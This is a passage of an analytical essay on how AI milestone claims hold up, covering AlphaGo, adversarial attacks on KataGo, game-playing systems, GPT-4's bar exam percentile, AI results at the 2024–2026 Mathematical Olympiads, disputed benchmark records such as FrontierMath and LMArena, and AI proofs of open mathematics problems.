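Go was the obvious next target because the methods that had worked for chess produced only amateur-level Go programs. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, for a prize of $1 million. Each side had two hours of thinking time per game, plus short overtime. Lee could study AlphaGo's games from the previous October against Fan Hui, a much weaker professional, but the program had since improved a great deal. AlphaGo won 4–1. Lee won the fourth game with an unexpected 78th move, after which AlphaGo made a series of poor replies.

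Later matches against humans confirmed the result. An improved version won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, and in May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's highest-rated player, 3–0. DeepMind then retired it from competition.

AlphaGo's successors are the best evidence that a game milestone can produce something of general use. AlphaZero used the same algorithm to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi purely by playing against itself. DeepMind's first announcement, in December 2017, reported 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish, a leading chess program. Chess programmers objected that Stockfish had played with a fixed minute per move, too little memory and an outdated version. The match had been unfair to Stockfish, but *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018)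 confirmed that AlphaZero was the stronger program. With normal time controls, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six.

The method has also worked outside games. DeepMind adapted it to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, a basic operation in computing. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof, which combines the AlphaZero algorithm with a language model to prove mathematical theorems.

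People often describe such Go programs as "superhuman". In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues began testing that description on KataGo, a free program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero and easily beats professionals. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), they trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs can beat it. The second program lets KataGo surround some of its stones with a ring-shaped group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring.

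Humans can carry out the attack themselves. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. The weakness has been hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, and new attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against the defended systems.

AlphaGo's victories were real despite these results. KataGo still beats nearly everyone who plays ordinary Go against it, and the attacker needed a huge number of practice games to find the flaw. Lee had five games and was trying to win by playing well. Such a match measures typical strength against good opponents, but it can miss a flaw that an opponent with enough practice could exploit almost every time. Missing a flaw like this hardly matters for a Go program, but it would matter for software that guards a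 bank, because attackers can probe that software as often as they like.

### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

Developers next turned to video games, where players act continuously and cannot see everything their opponents do. This made fair conditions harder to define.

OpenAI chose *Dota 2*, in which two teams of five each pick their characters, called heroes, from a pool of more than 100. Its system, OpenAI Five, lost two exhibition games to professionals at the game's world championship in August 2018. In April 2019 it beat the reigning champions, OG, by two games to none, which OpenAI announced as the first AI victory over world champions in an e-sport. Both teams had to choose from only 17 heroes, and certain items were unavailable. The smaller pool greatly simplified the game, allowing about 4.9 million possible pairings of two teams, compared with about 22 quadrillion for the full pool of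 roughly 117 heroes at the time.

OpenAI disclosed the restrictions and later let the public play against OpenAI Five for a few days under the same rules. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. These results are strong evidence of its ability in the restricted game, and much better evidence than a two-game match. Nobody knows how it would have done in the full game, because OpenAI retired it.

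OpenAI reused some of its *Dota 2* work. It used the same learning algorithm and much of the same software to train a robotic hand to turn a block in its fingers. It later used the algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, to train language models on human feedback. OpenAI had published the algorithm in 2017, before the big matches, so the *Dota 2* project's main contribution was to show that it worked at a very large scale.

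DeepMind's AlphaStar played *StarCraft II*, a war game in which professionals carry out hundreds of actions a minute. In matches that DeepMind broadcast in January 2019, it beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind stressed that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than Komincz's 390. Players objected that, despite this average, AlphaStar made short bursts of far more precise actions than a human could manage when battles were being decided. AlphaStar also saw the whole visible map at once, while a human has to move a camera around it. When DeepMind tried a version that had to move a camera, Komincz beat it in a live game.

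DeepMind changed the test in response to these objections. For *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues gave AlphaStar a camera-like view and limited its bursts of actions. A professional player approved both restrictions. They also made AlphaStar play all three of the game's races instead of just one, and entered it anonymously on the public server. Under these conditions it ranked above 99.8% of active players. The result was remarkable, but weaker than the 10–0 record against professionals had suggested. DeepMind hoped the methods would help with problems such as weather prediction, but later systems that depend on AlphaStar are harder to name than ones that depend on AlphaZero.

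### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. The Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to decide who may practise law, has 200 multiple-choice questions and a written part. No exam board took part in the trial. Researchers and staff of Casetext, a company that was selling a legal assistant built on GPT-4, ran the trial and marked the essays themselves. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2023), written by some of them, describes the trial.

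GPT-4's reported score was 298 out of 400, comfortably above the pass mark in every state that uses the exam. Turning this score into a percentile requires a group of people to compare it with. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that the figure of about 90% matched February sittings of the exam in Illinois. Most law graduates sit the exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. The February group therefore contains an unusual number of people who have already failed, and its scores are much lower. Martínez estimated where GPT-4 would stand in other groups:

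| Comparison group | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays only |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at a recent July sitting in Illinois | below 69th | about 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. Suppose 100 people take the exam for the first time and GPT-4 outscores 62 of them. If 27 of the 100 fail, all 27 are among those 62, so GPT-4 outscores 35 of the 73 who passed, or 48%. A reader who hears "top 10%" probably imagines a comparison with lawyers, and the bottom row comes closest to that.

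Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the essay marks, because the markers were not trained bar examiners and did not follow the official marking guidelines. The total of 298 may therefore also be too high. GPT-4 very probably still passed, and it did far better than GPT-3.5 by any of these measures. The error was in the percentile, the part of the announcement that most people repeated.

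An exam pass is also weak evidence about legal work. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2023), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, had law students complete realistic tasks, such as drafting a contract, with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 made them much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. It was useful, but it helped less than one would expect from a top-10% lawyer. In June 2023 Thomson Reuters agreed to buy Casetext for $650 million. The bar exam result may have raised the price, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

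### The Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and 2025

Quanta Magazine reported in 2020 that researchers saw the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) as an ideal proving ground for machines meant to think like humans. Google DeepMind was the first to come close to a gold medal, in July 2024, when its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together finished one point short. They solved the contest's hardest problem, which only five students solved, but failed both problems in combinatorics, the math of counting and arrangement.

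The IMO supplied the problems, and the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the answers by the contest's rules. Google DeepMind disclosed that the working conditions were very different from the students'. People translated the problems for the systems, which took from minutes to three days on each one. During that time, AlphaProof kept training itself on variations of the contest problems. "Silver-medal standard" was a fair description of the proofs, but a student who worked for three days would not have received a medal. According to Scientific American, Gowers expected the methods to be useful beyond olympiads and the times to fall, and the times did fall within a year.

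According to Scientific American (2025), a three-person team at OpenAI decided a few months before the 2025 IMO to use the contest's problems to train a model to think for hours and write proofs. An IMO marker quoted in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* said that there were no formal agreements or regulations for AI participation. For its private evaluation, OpenAI had three former medallists grade the proofs and required them to agree on each score.

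OpenAI announced its result before Google did, which started a dispute about timing. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* collects both companies' accounts. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, wrote that the IMO's board had asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the IMO had approached the company only about a formal-language version of the contest, which it had declined. He added that OpenAI had spoken before announcing to a board member, who asked it to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so.

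Both accounts could be true. Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI quoted in the same article, reported that the companies working with the IMO had met its representatives on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing until the 28th. OpenAI was not part of that process, so it may not have known about the later date, though it could easily have asked.

The early announcement put pressure on others to publicize their own results quickly. In *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), one of the IMO's markers, complained that an AI company had published its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals. At dinner afterwards, employees of another company approached markers with laptops and asked them to grade its model's solutions on the spot. IMO marking uses confidential marking schemes and discussion among several markers, so a quick check over dinner is much less reliable.

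In a statement reprinted in The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025), IMO president Gregor Dolinar said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing was used, whether humans were involved, and whether the results could be reproduced. Even official marking therefore left doubts about how a company had obtained its score.

The mathematician Terence Tao, who attended the contest, explained why those doubts matter. He imagined a team leader who gives the students several days per problem, rewrites the questions, lets all six students work together, and submits only the best of their answers. If no answer is good enough, the leader quietly withdraws. With this help, students who might not reliably win bronze under normal rules could win gold. Tao was not accusing any one company, but any of them could keep a bad result private,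 whereas a student's score is published even if it is zero.

Readers who checked the published proofs generally found them correct, but it was less clear how much the score revealed about AI models in general. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* notes that the gold threshold was exactly 35 points, so one point fewer would have meant silver. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* rated the unsolved sixth problem as very hard, but found that the obvious approach works on the fifth. A slightly different mix of problems could have led to a different medal.

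Publicly available models did far worse. All of those that *MathArena* (2025) tested on the same problems scored below 40%, compared with 83% for the two private systems. Yet a Google researcher told Axios that the contest model was "actually very close" to the main Gemini model. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang put public models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, into a harness that repeatedly checks and corrects its own proofs, and it solved five of the six problems. An early version received hints, such as a suggestion to use induction on the first problem. Much of the gap between public and private systems may therefore have come from elicitation rather than from a better underlying model.

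Brown claimed that OpenAI's result was unlike earlier ones in Go, poker and *Dota 2* because the model was general rather than built for the contest. The first independent sign that such skills carried over came two months later, when Gemini achieved a gold-medal result at a university programming contest. Lin and Cheng (2025) wrote in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that this result built directly on the IMO work. But programming contests, like olympiads, have short, hard problems with answers that judges can check.

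### The 2026 Olympiad

AI entries followed a clearer procedure in 2026. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished. According to 网易's *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金，第三题解法让冠军选手直呼优雅* (2026), an enthusiastic Chinese news article, staff could keep the system running but not help it, and IMO markers from several countries graded the proofs. RedNote's perfect score came from dots-note-3.0, which Chen describes as the lightest of the company's three new models. Huawei's came from Celia, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The IMO's closing notice (2026) does not mention AI, so the public account of both scores comes mostly from the companies and the press.

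The conditions still differed from those of the students, who had pen and paper, while dots-note-3.0 could write and run Python programs. It also worked in a loop much like Huang and Yang's. According to 机器之心's *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), the model writes several candidate proofs, looks for gaps in them, then corrects and combines them, over several rounds if necessary. Organisers can set stricter terms, as the artificial intelligence olympiad IOAI (2026) did by denying awards to models that the public cannot use.

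RedNote itself treats the perfect score as a limited result. Its researchers classify olympiad problems as short tasks with easily checked answers, and most everyday tasks as long ones whose results are hard to check. They have built a benchmark of 200 simulated tasks, such as renovating a home or looking for a job, with a median length of 29 days. They hope that a model that can find mistakes in its own proofs will also notice when it has misunderstood a customer. This is plausible, but the IMO does not test it.

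Within mathematics, the ability has spread quickly. Cline, a company that makes a coding tool, ran eight models on the 2026 IMO problems and had the proofs graded blind. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that a model anyone can download scored 30 points, one above the gold cut-off, at about 1/140 of the cost of Claude Fable 5. This was a vendor's own test, and the headline result is the cheapest success among eight models, so luck may account for a point or two. Even so, a year earlier no public model without a special harness had come near that score.

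### What case histories can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a mechanism occurs. Martínez's figures show that the choice of comparison group can raise a percentile by more than 20 points, and the graders' dinner shows that competition for attention can disrupt the checking of results. The histories also give reason not to dismiss a claim because its first evidence was poor. AlphaZero's first chess match was played under unfair conditions, and Deep Blue's match was far too short, but later tests supported the conclusions people had drawn from them.

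These case histories cannot show how common such problems are. The cases are famous because a company announced a success, and critics examined some of them unusually closely because they suspected a problem. Researchers rarely re-analyze accurate, uncontroversial announcements, and failed attempts at a milestone often leave no public record. To estimate how often developers overstate their results, researchers would need to draw up a list of announcements in advance and apply the same checks to each one.

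## Record scores on named benchmarks

Benchmark records are easier to check than matches, because testers can often rerun the same questions with another version of the model or another harness. Several famous records look less impressive after such a check. Most of the scores were accurate for one testing set-up, but readers wrongly assumed that they also applied to the product on sale, or that rival models had been tested in the same way.

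### Baidu's extra submissions to ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its yearly challenge was the best-known test of computer vision in the early 2010s. A system had five guesses at the main object in each photograph. The organisers kept the test answers secret and scored entries on a server, with a limit of two submissions a week. In May 2015 the Chinese search company Baidu announced a record low error rate of 4.58%, ahead of Google and Microsoft, but soon had to withdraw the claim and apologise, according to Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015).

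On 19 May ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had got round the weekly limit on submissions by opening several accounts. On 2 June ImageNet (2015) identified the group as Baidu and reported that it had made at least 200 submissions from at least 30 accounts in under six months, when the limit would have allowed about 48. More than 40 of them came in five days in March. The organisers warned that this let a team pick whichever of many similar systems happened to score best and use the test results to guide its research. They asked Baidu to stay out of the challenge for 12 months.

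Baidu's error rate of 4.58% was 0.24 percentage points lower than Google's 4.82%, and picking the luckiest system probably doesn't explain that whole lead. On a test of 100,000 photographs, a score near 4.58% varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.07 points. The best of 200 equally good systems would beat their average by about 0.18 points if their errors were independent, and by less if they tended to fail on the same photographs. Choosing methods by their test results could have added more to the lead, but nobody outside Baidu can tell how much.

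Baidu's use of 30 accounts to exceed the submission limit is the clearest example of rule-breaking among the famous benchmark records. It counts as cheating if it was deliberate, and using so many accounts is hard to explain as carelessness. Ren Wu, who led the team, first apologised for a "mistake". Baidu then held an inquiry, blamed a team leader and dismissed Wu. He told AIwire (2015) that "we didn't break any rules" and that the allegation of cheating was baseless. His denial is hard to reconcile with his apology for exceeding the limit, but it leaves the intent behind the extra accounts in dispute.

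### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4 on MMLU

In December 2023, Google announced that its new model, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Google called it the first model to outperform human experts, whose score the MMLU paper had estimated at 89.8%. Google gave GPT-4's score as 86.4%.

The two models had taken the test differently. OpenAI had shown GPT-4 five example questions and then taken a single answer to each test question. Google had Gemini Ultra reason in writing and sampled 32 answers per question. If enough of the 32 agreed, the majority answer counted. Otherwise Google used the single answer that the model would give without sampling. Google's technical report also included scores for both models under both procedures:

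| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 sampled answers with a vote | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points in the top row, and Gemini Ultra leads by the same margin in the bottom row. The headline compared Gemini Ultra's bottom-row score with GPT-4's top-row score. Less than a week later, Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, reported 90.1% for GPT-4, which took the record solely through more elaborate prompts.

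Sampling 32 answers is a reasonable way to find out the most a model can do, which is often what a safety tester wants to know. But chatbot users normally get one answer per question, so the top row is closer to ordinary use. The headline is a mild case of selective reporting. Google labelled the two procedures in its comparison table and published the less flattering figures, so there is little basis for accusing it of concealment.

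### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, an unreleased model, had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath. The previous best was 2.0%. Fortune (2025) noted that the problems were new and unpublished, which was supposed to prevent contamination. But the announcement did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had most of the answers, which raised doubts about who had seen the questions.

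Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore test its models on FrontierMath as often as it liked during development, while its rivals could not. Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before launching the benchmark in November but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.

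More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. They signed confidentiality agreements and could not discuss the problems even by email. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Epoch AI admitted that its contract had allowed it to tell them an AI company was the sponsor, and that many did not know. Some might well have refused to take part if they had known. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised and wrote that "our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work".

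The mathematicians had reason to feel misled even if the 25% score was sound. OpenAI could have inflated it by training o3 on the problems, or by using FrontierMath scores to choose among versions of the model. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied both. He wrote, in statements collected by Effective Altruism Forum user bruce, that OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after it finalized the training data, and that staff had looked at o3's results only after picking the final version. If so, o3 had no more advantage than on a held-out test. The denial is specific and plausible, since OpenAI announced the score only six weeks after the benchmark's launch, but outsiders cannot check it.

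Epoch AI also could not confirm OpenAI's score at the time. Besiroglu had described a held-out set as if it already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, corrected him, saying it was still in development. Glazer believed OpenAI's figure but wrote that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had run its own test.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI soon scored it at about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, treated the discrepancy as a reason to examine benchmark claims more closely. Three parts of the set-up had changed:

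- OpenAI had used far more computing. Mark Chen, its research chief, had said at the launch that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", in a remark that BusinessGhana reprinted. OpenAI's chart in December had also included a lower score, close to the one Epoch AI found.
- The model was different. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou of OpenAI, who explained that the company had since made o3 cheaper to run and more useful in general.
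- Epoch AI used a newer version of the benchmark, with 290 problems instead of 180.

These differences could easily account for the whole drop, so the drop is weak evidence that o3 had seen the answers. Even 10% was five times the previous record.

Tests of later OpenAI models are more informative about the effect of access, because by then Epoch AI was withholding some problems from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the other 53. If the two groups are equally hard, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. On Tier 4, a smaller set of research-level problems, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems that OpenAI could not see, solving 55% of those 20 compared with 25% of the 28 that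 OpenAI could see. In an earlier test, GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of which were held out, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

These samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit from access, and they provide no direct evidence about o3. But they make it hard to accept Branford and Kraft's view that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". The conflict of interest was hidden, and the headline selectively featured the score from the most generous settings, but neither tuning to the test nor cheating has been proven.

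Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Scores on the old version, including o3's, are therefore less reliable than they looked. They may well be too low, since a correct solution fails when the answer key is wrong.

Three months later OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98% on the corrected Tier 4, where the best score had been about 5% at launch in July 2025. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that AI systems have solved every problem in the tier at least once and that Epoch AI has declared it saturated. The suspicious record of December 2024 was an early sign of real and very fast improvement in mathematics.

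### o3 on ARC-AGI

OpenAI announced another record for o3 on the same day, on the ARC-AGI benchmark, this time with an outside tester. In each ARC-AGI task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies that rule to a new grid. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested o3 on 100 unpublished tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a score of 75.7% with six attempts per task and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, had scored 5%.

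The higher-scoring run used about 172 times as much computing as the cheaper run and scored 12 points higher. ARC Prize currently estimates that it cost $4,560 per task, or $456,000 for the 100 tasks, compared with $26 per task for the cheaper run and about $5 per task to pay a human.

OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training set. This was legitimate, because ARC Prize publishes those tasks for training and they are separate from the 100 hidden ones. OpenAI staff described the tasks as a tiny fraction of o3's training data. But ARC Prize had no version of o3 to test that hadn't been trained on them, so it could not tell how much the training had helped.

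When OpenAI released o3 to the public, the scores were much lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium, o3 failed to return seven of the 100 answers, which ARC Prize marked wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%. At the high setting, o3 returned only 37 answers and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize did not treat this as a score because the tasks o3 answered were probably the easier ones.

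OpenAI confirmed that the public o3 was a different model from the earlier version. It had less compute, could process images, was not directly trained on ARC-AGI and was tuned for chat. With so many changes at once, nobody can say how much each one mattered. ARC Prize's two posts also describe the earlier version's training differently. The later post mentions 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could also include public test tasks. The first post's wording is more specific and probably correct.

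OpenAI tuned the model openly and within the rules, and used an unusual amount of elicitation. On the first day ARC Prize disclosed the number of attempts, the 172-fold difference in computing and the training, though it added a dollar cost for the larger run only later. There is no evidence that OpenAI tried to deceive anyone. ARC Prize called o3 a "genuine breakthrough", which seems fair for the model it tested. It also reported that a large group of specialised programs that used little computing could together score 81% on another hidden set of ARC-AGI tasks, so a high score did not require a generally capable model. The main confusion came from the name "o3", which OpenAI used for both the system that set the record and the weaker one that people could buy.

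By 2026 the dispute was about the harness rather than the model. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games whose rules the player must discover. In July, OpenAI objected to the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did far better with OpenAI's own harness, which kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long histories. In September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the newer model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9%, at lower cost, with one that preserves reasoning.

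GPT-6 Astra's higher score, 99.9%, may be the more realistic one here, because programmers who use OpenAI's service can switch on the same settings. But a popular comparison of that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% was misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, though TNW had itself repeated the comparison. This is the same mistake as in the MMLU headline. A fair comparison, with both models on the standard harness, is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

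### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

Meta put a different model on the LMArena leaderboard from the one it released. When it launched its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it in second place. Meta disclosed in a note on its chart that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version". People who downloaded Maverick got another version, and soon noticed that it wrote quite differently from the experimental one, which gave long, chatty answers with plenty of emoji.

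LMArena then added the downloadable version to its leaderboard, where it came 32nd, behind models many months old and well over 100 rating points below the experimental version. Luck cannot explain that gap, since picking the best of Meta's 27 private versions would have gained only about 22 points if all were equally good. LMArena's users did prefer the experimental version, but some of its appeal was probably superficial, as it dropped from second place to fifth when LMArena adjusted for length and formatting.

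A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", and that this one was a chat-optimised version that also performed well on LMArena. LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He attributed complaints about uneven quality to technical problems in the first days after release.

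Meta tuned a chat version of its model to the test, then reported selectively by advertising that version's rating to promote a model that lacked the tuning. LMArena's rules did not clearly forbid this at the time. Meta certainly chose the chat version on purpose, but the note on the chart makes it harder to prove that Meta intended to deceive.

Yann LeCun said the results "were fudged a little bit" in an interview with the *Financial Times*, published in January 2026 as he was leaving Meta. The remark is weaker evidence than a confession, though people often cite it as one. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that LeCun had recently said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was also starting a company built on a rival approach. His account of switching models between benchmarks fits what Meta had already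 admitted about LMArena, but it does not support the rumour about test questions. LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

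## Famous open problems in mathematics as milestones

By 2026, AI developers were running out of mathematics tests that could still make news. Several models had perfect scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad, and FrontierMath's hardest tier was saturated fourteen months after its launch. An unsolved problem has no answer key to leak, and solving one makes a better story than gaining a few percentage points on a test. *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* (Harvey, 2026) says mathematics used to be "AI's safest trophy case", with its medals and its problems with known answers.

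Developers also have scientific reasons. Sebastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu of OpenAI see mathematics as the key test on the way to human-level AI, as they explain in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*. Research problems, unlike contest problems, also require long arguments in specialised fields, as OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) points out.

The proofs of 2026 are real, and some of them settled questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. But outsiders often could not learn from the announcements how often the model had failed, how much a success had cost, or how much people had helped.

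### A literature search announced as a discovery

The first big claim that AI had solved open problems was wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, objected. He explained that the site marked a problem as open if he knew of no solution, and that GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

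The search was still useful, since old solutions can sit for decades in papers that nobody connects with the problem. But finding an existing proof is very different from inventing one, and an outsider could not have told from Weil's post which GPT-5 had done.

AI systems soon solved some Erdős problems themselves. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, many of these were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. *FrontierMath Erdős* also describes a more systematic attempt, in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-searching program on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers and researchers had by then translated into a formal language. The program resolved nine, or 2.5%. Those nine statements belonged to seven problems, of which Adamczewski and Bloom count four as unambiguously resolved. Even when every attempt is reported, people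 can disagree by about a factor of two over how many succeeded.

### The unit distance conjecture and Tao's four criticisms

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced a much more important result, an unreleased model's disproof of a conjecture by Erdős. He had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. Bloom, who had corrected Weil seven months earlier, wrote with Adamczewski that this solution and those of two other famous Erdős problems were "a watershed moment". By August, OpenAI could list five papers by mathematicians that followed from the disproof, including one co-written by Bloom that disproves another well-known conjecture.

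On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when certain algebraic maps can be reversed. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5.

That summer Terence Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians that such evidence had mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom summarise his four criticisms:

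- Reporting bias: developers announce successes and not failures, so nobody outside can calculate a success rate.
- Undisclosed cost: they often leave out the number of attempts and the computing they used.
- Human help: without the prompts, readers cannot tell how far skilled mathematicians steered the model.
- Contamination: it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

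Even if the proofs are correct, a list of solved problems can't show how likely a model is to solve a new one. A mathematician deciding whether to spend a grant on AI needs to know that likelihood.

Contamination is the hardest of the four to judge. At one extreme, a model repeats a published solution, as GPT-5 did in 2025. Closer to the other extreme, it combines known techniques in a new way, as human mathematicians do in much legitimate research.

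### OpenAI's ten results of August 2026

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August, presented "a selection of ten results" from an internal version of its next model, Astra. They included a new limit on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a "non-sofic" group, an algebraic object that finite structures cannot approximate. Staff prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote each argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI said the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000.

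OpenAI did not report how many problems it had tried, which Willison (2026) noticed the same day. A month later, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mathstodon user, passed on a rumour that the number was about 500, which would make the success rate about 2%. The rumour may be wrong, but it illustrates how much the cost per solution depends on the number of attempts. The ten solutions cost $2,000, or $200 each. If OpenAI tried 500 problems and spent as much on each failure, it paid $100,000 in all, or $10,000 per solution.

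Some mathematicians complained that OpenAI had given too little credit to earlier work. OpenAI had first said the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Howlett reported in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that this was untrue of two of the most exciting results. The sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Steven Miller and a collaborator, but OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. Miller called the pattern systematic and said it pointed to research misconduct. The key step for the non-sofic group combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit and blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI later reworded its announcement.

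His explanation fits the "no progress" claim in the announcement, but not Miller's complaint, which was about the paper itself. Either way, readers were led to think these fields had been more stuck than they were. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a related criticism, that AI had not opened up significant new areas of theory and had benefited from problems nobody had directly tackled for years. That criticism can be taken too far. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both of the earlier papers on groups, called the new step "creative and at the same time elementary". Those papers had been public since 2019, and no human had combined them.

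### The race for Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether they can break down. This was one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, six of which were still open in the summer of 2026. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled the question. The proof shows that, under the equations, a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can drive its speed to infinity in a finite time, which is impossible in a real fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the result had passed a check in Lean.

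OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) recounts that the effort began on 1 September, when staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Inspired by this and by the strength of their new model, they set it to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other important ones. The case shows how rivalry over a milestone can determine what a developer does with its computers.

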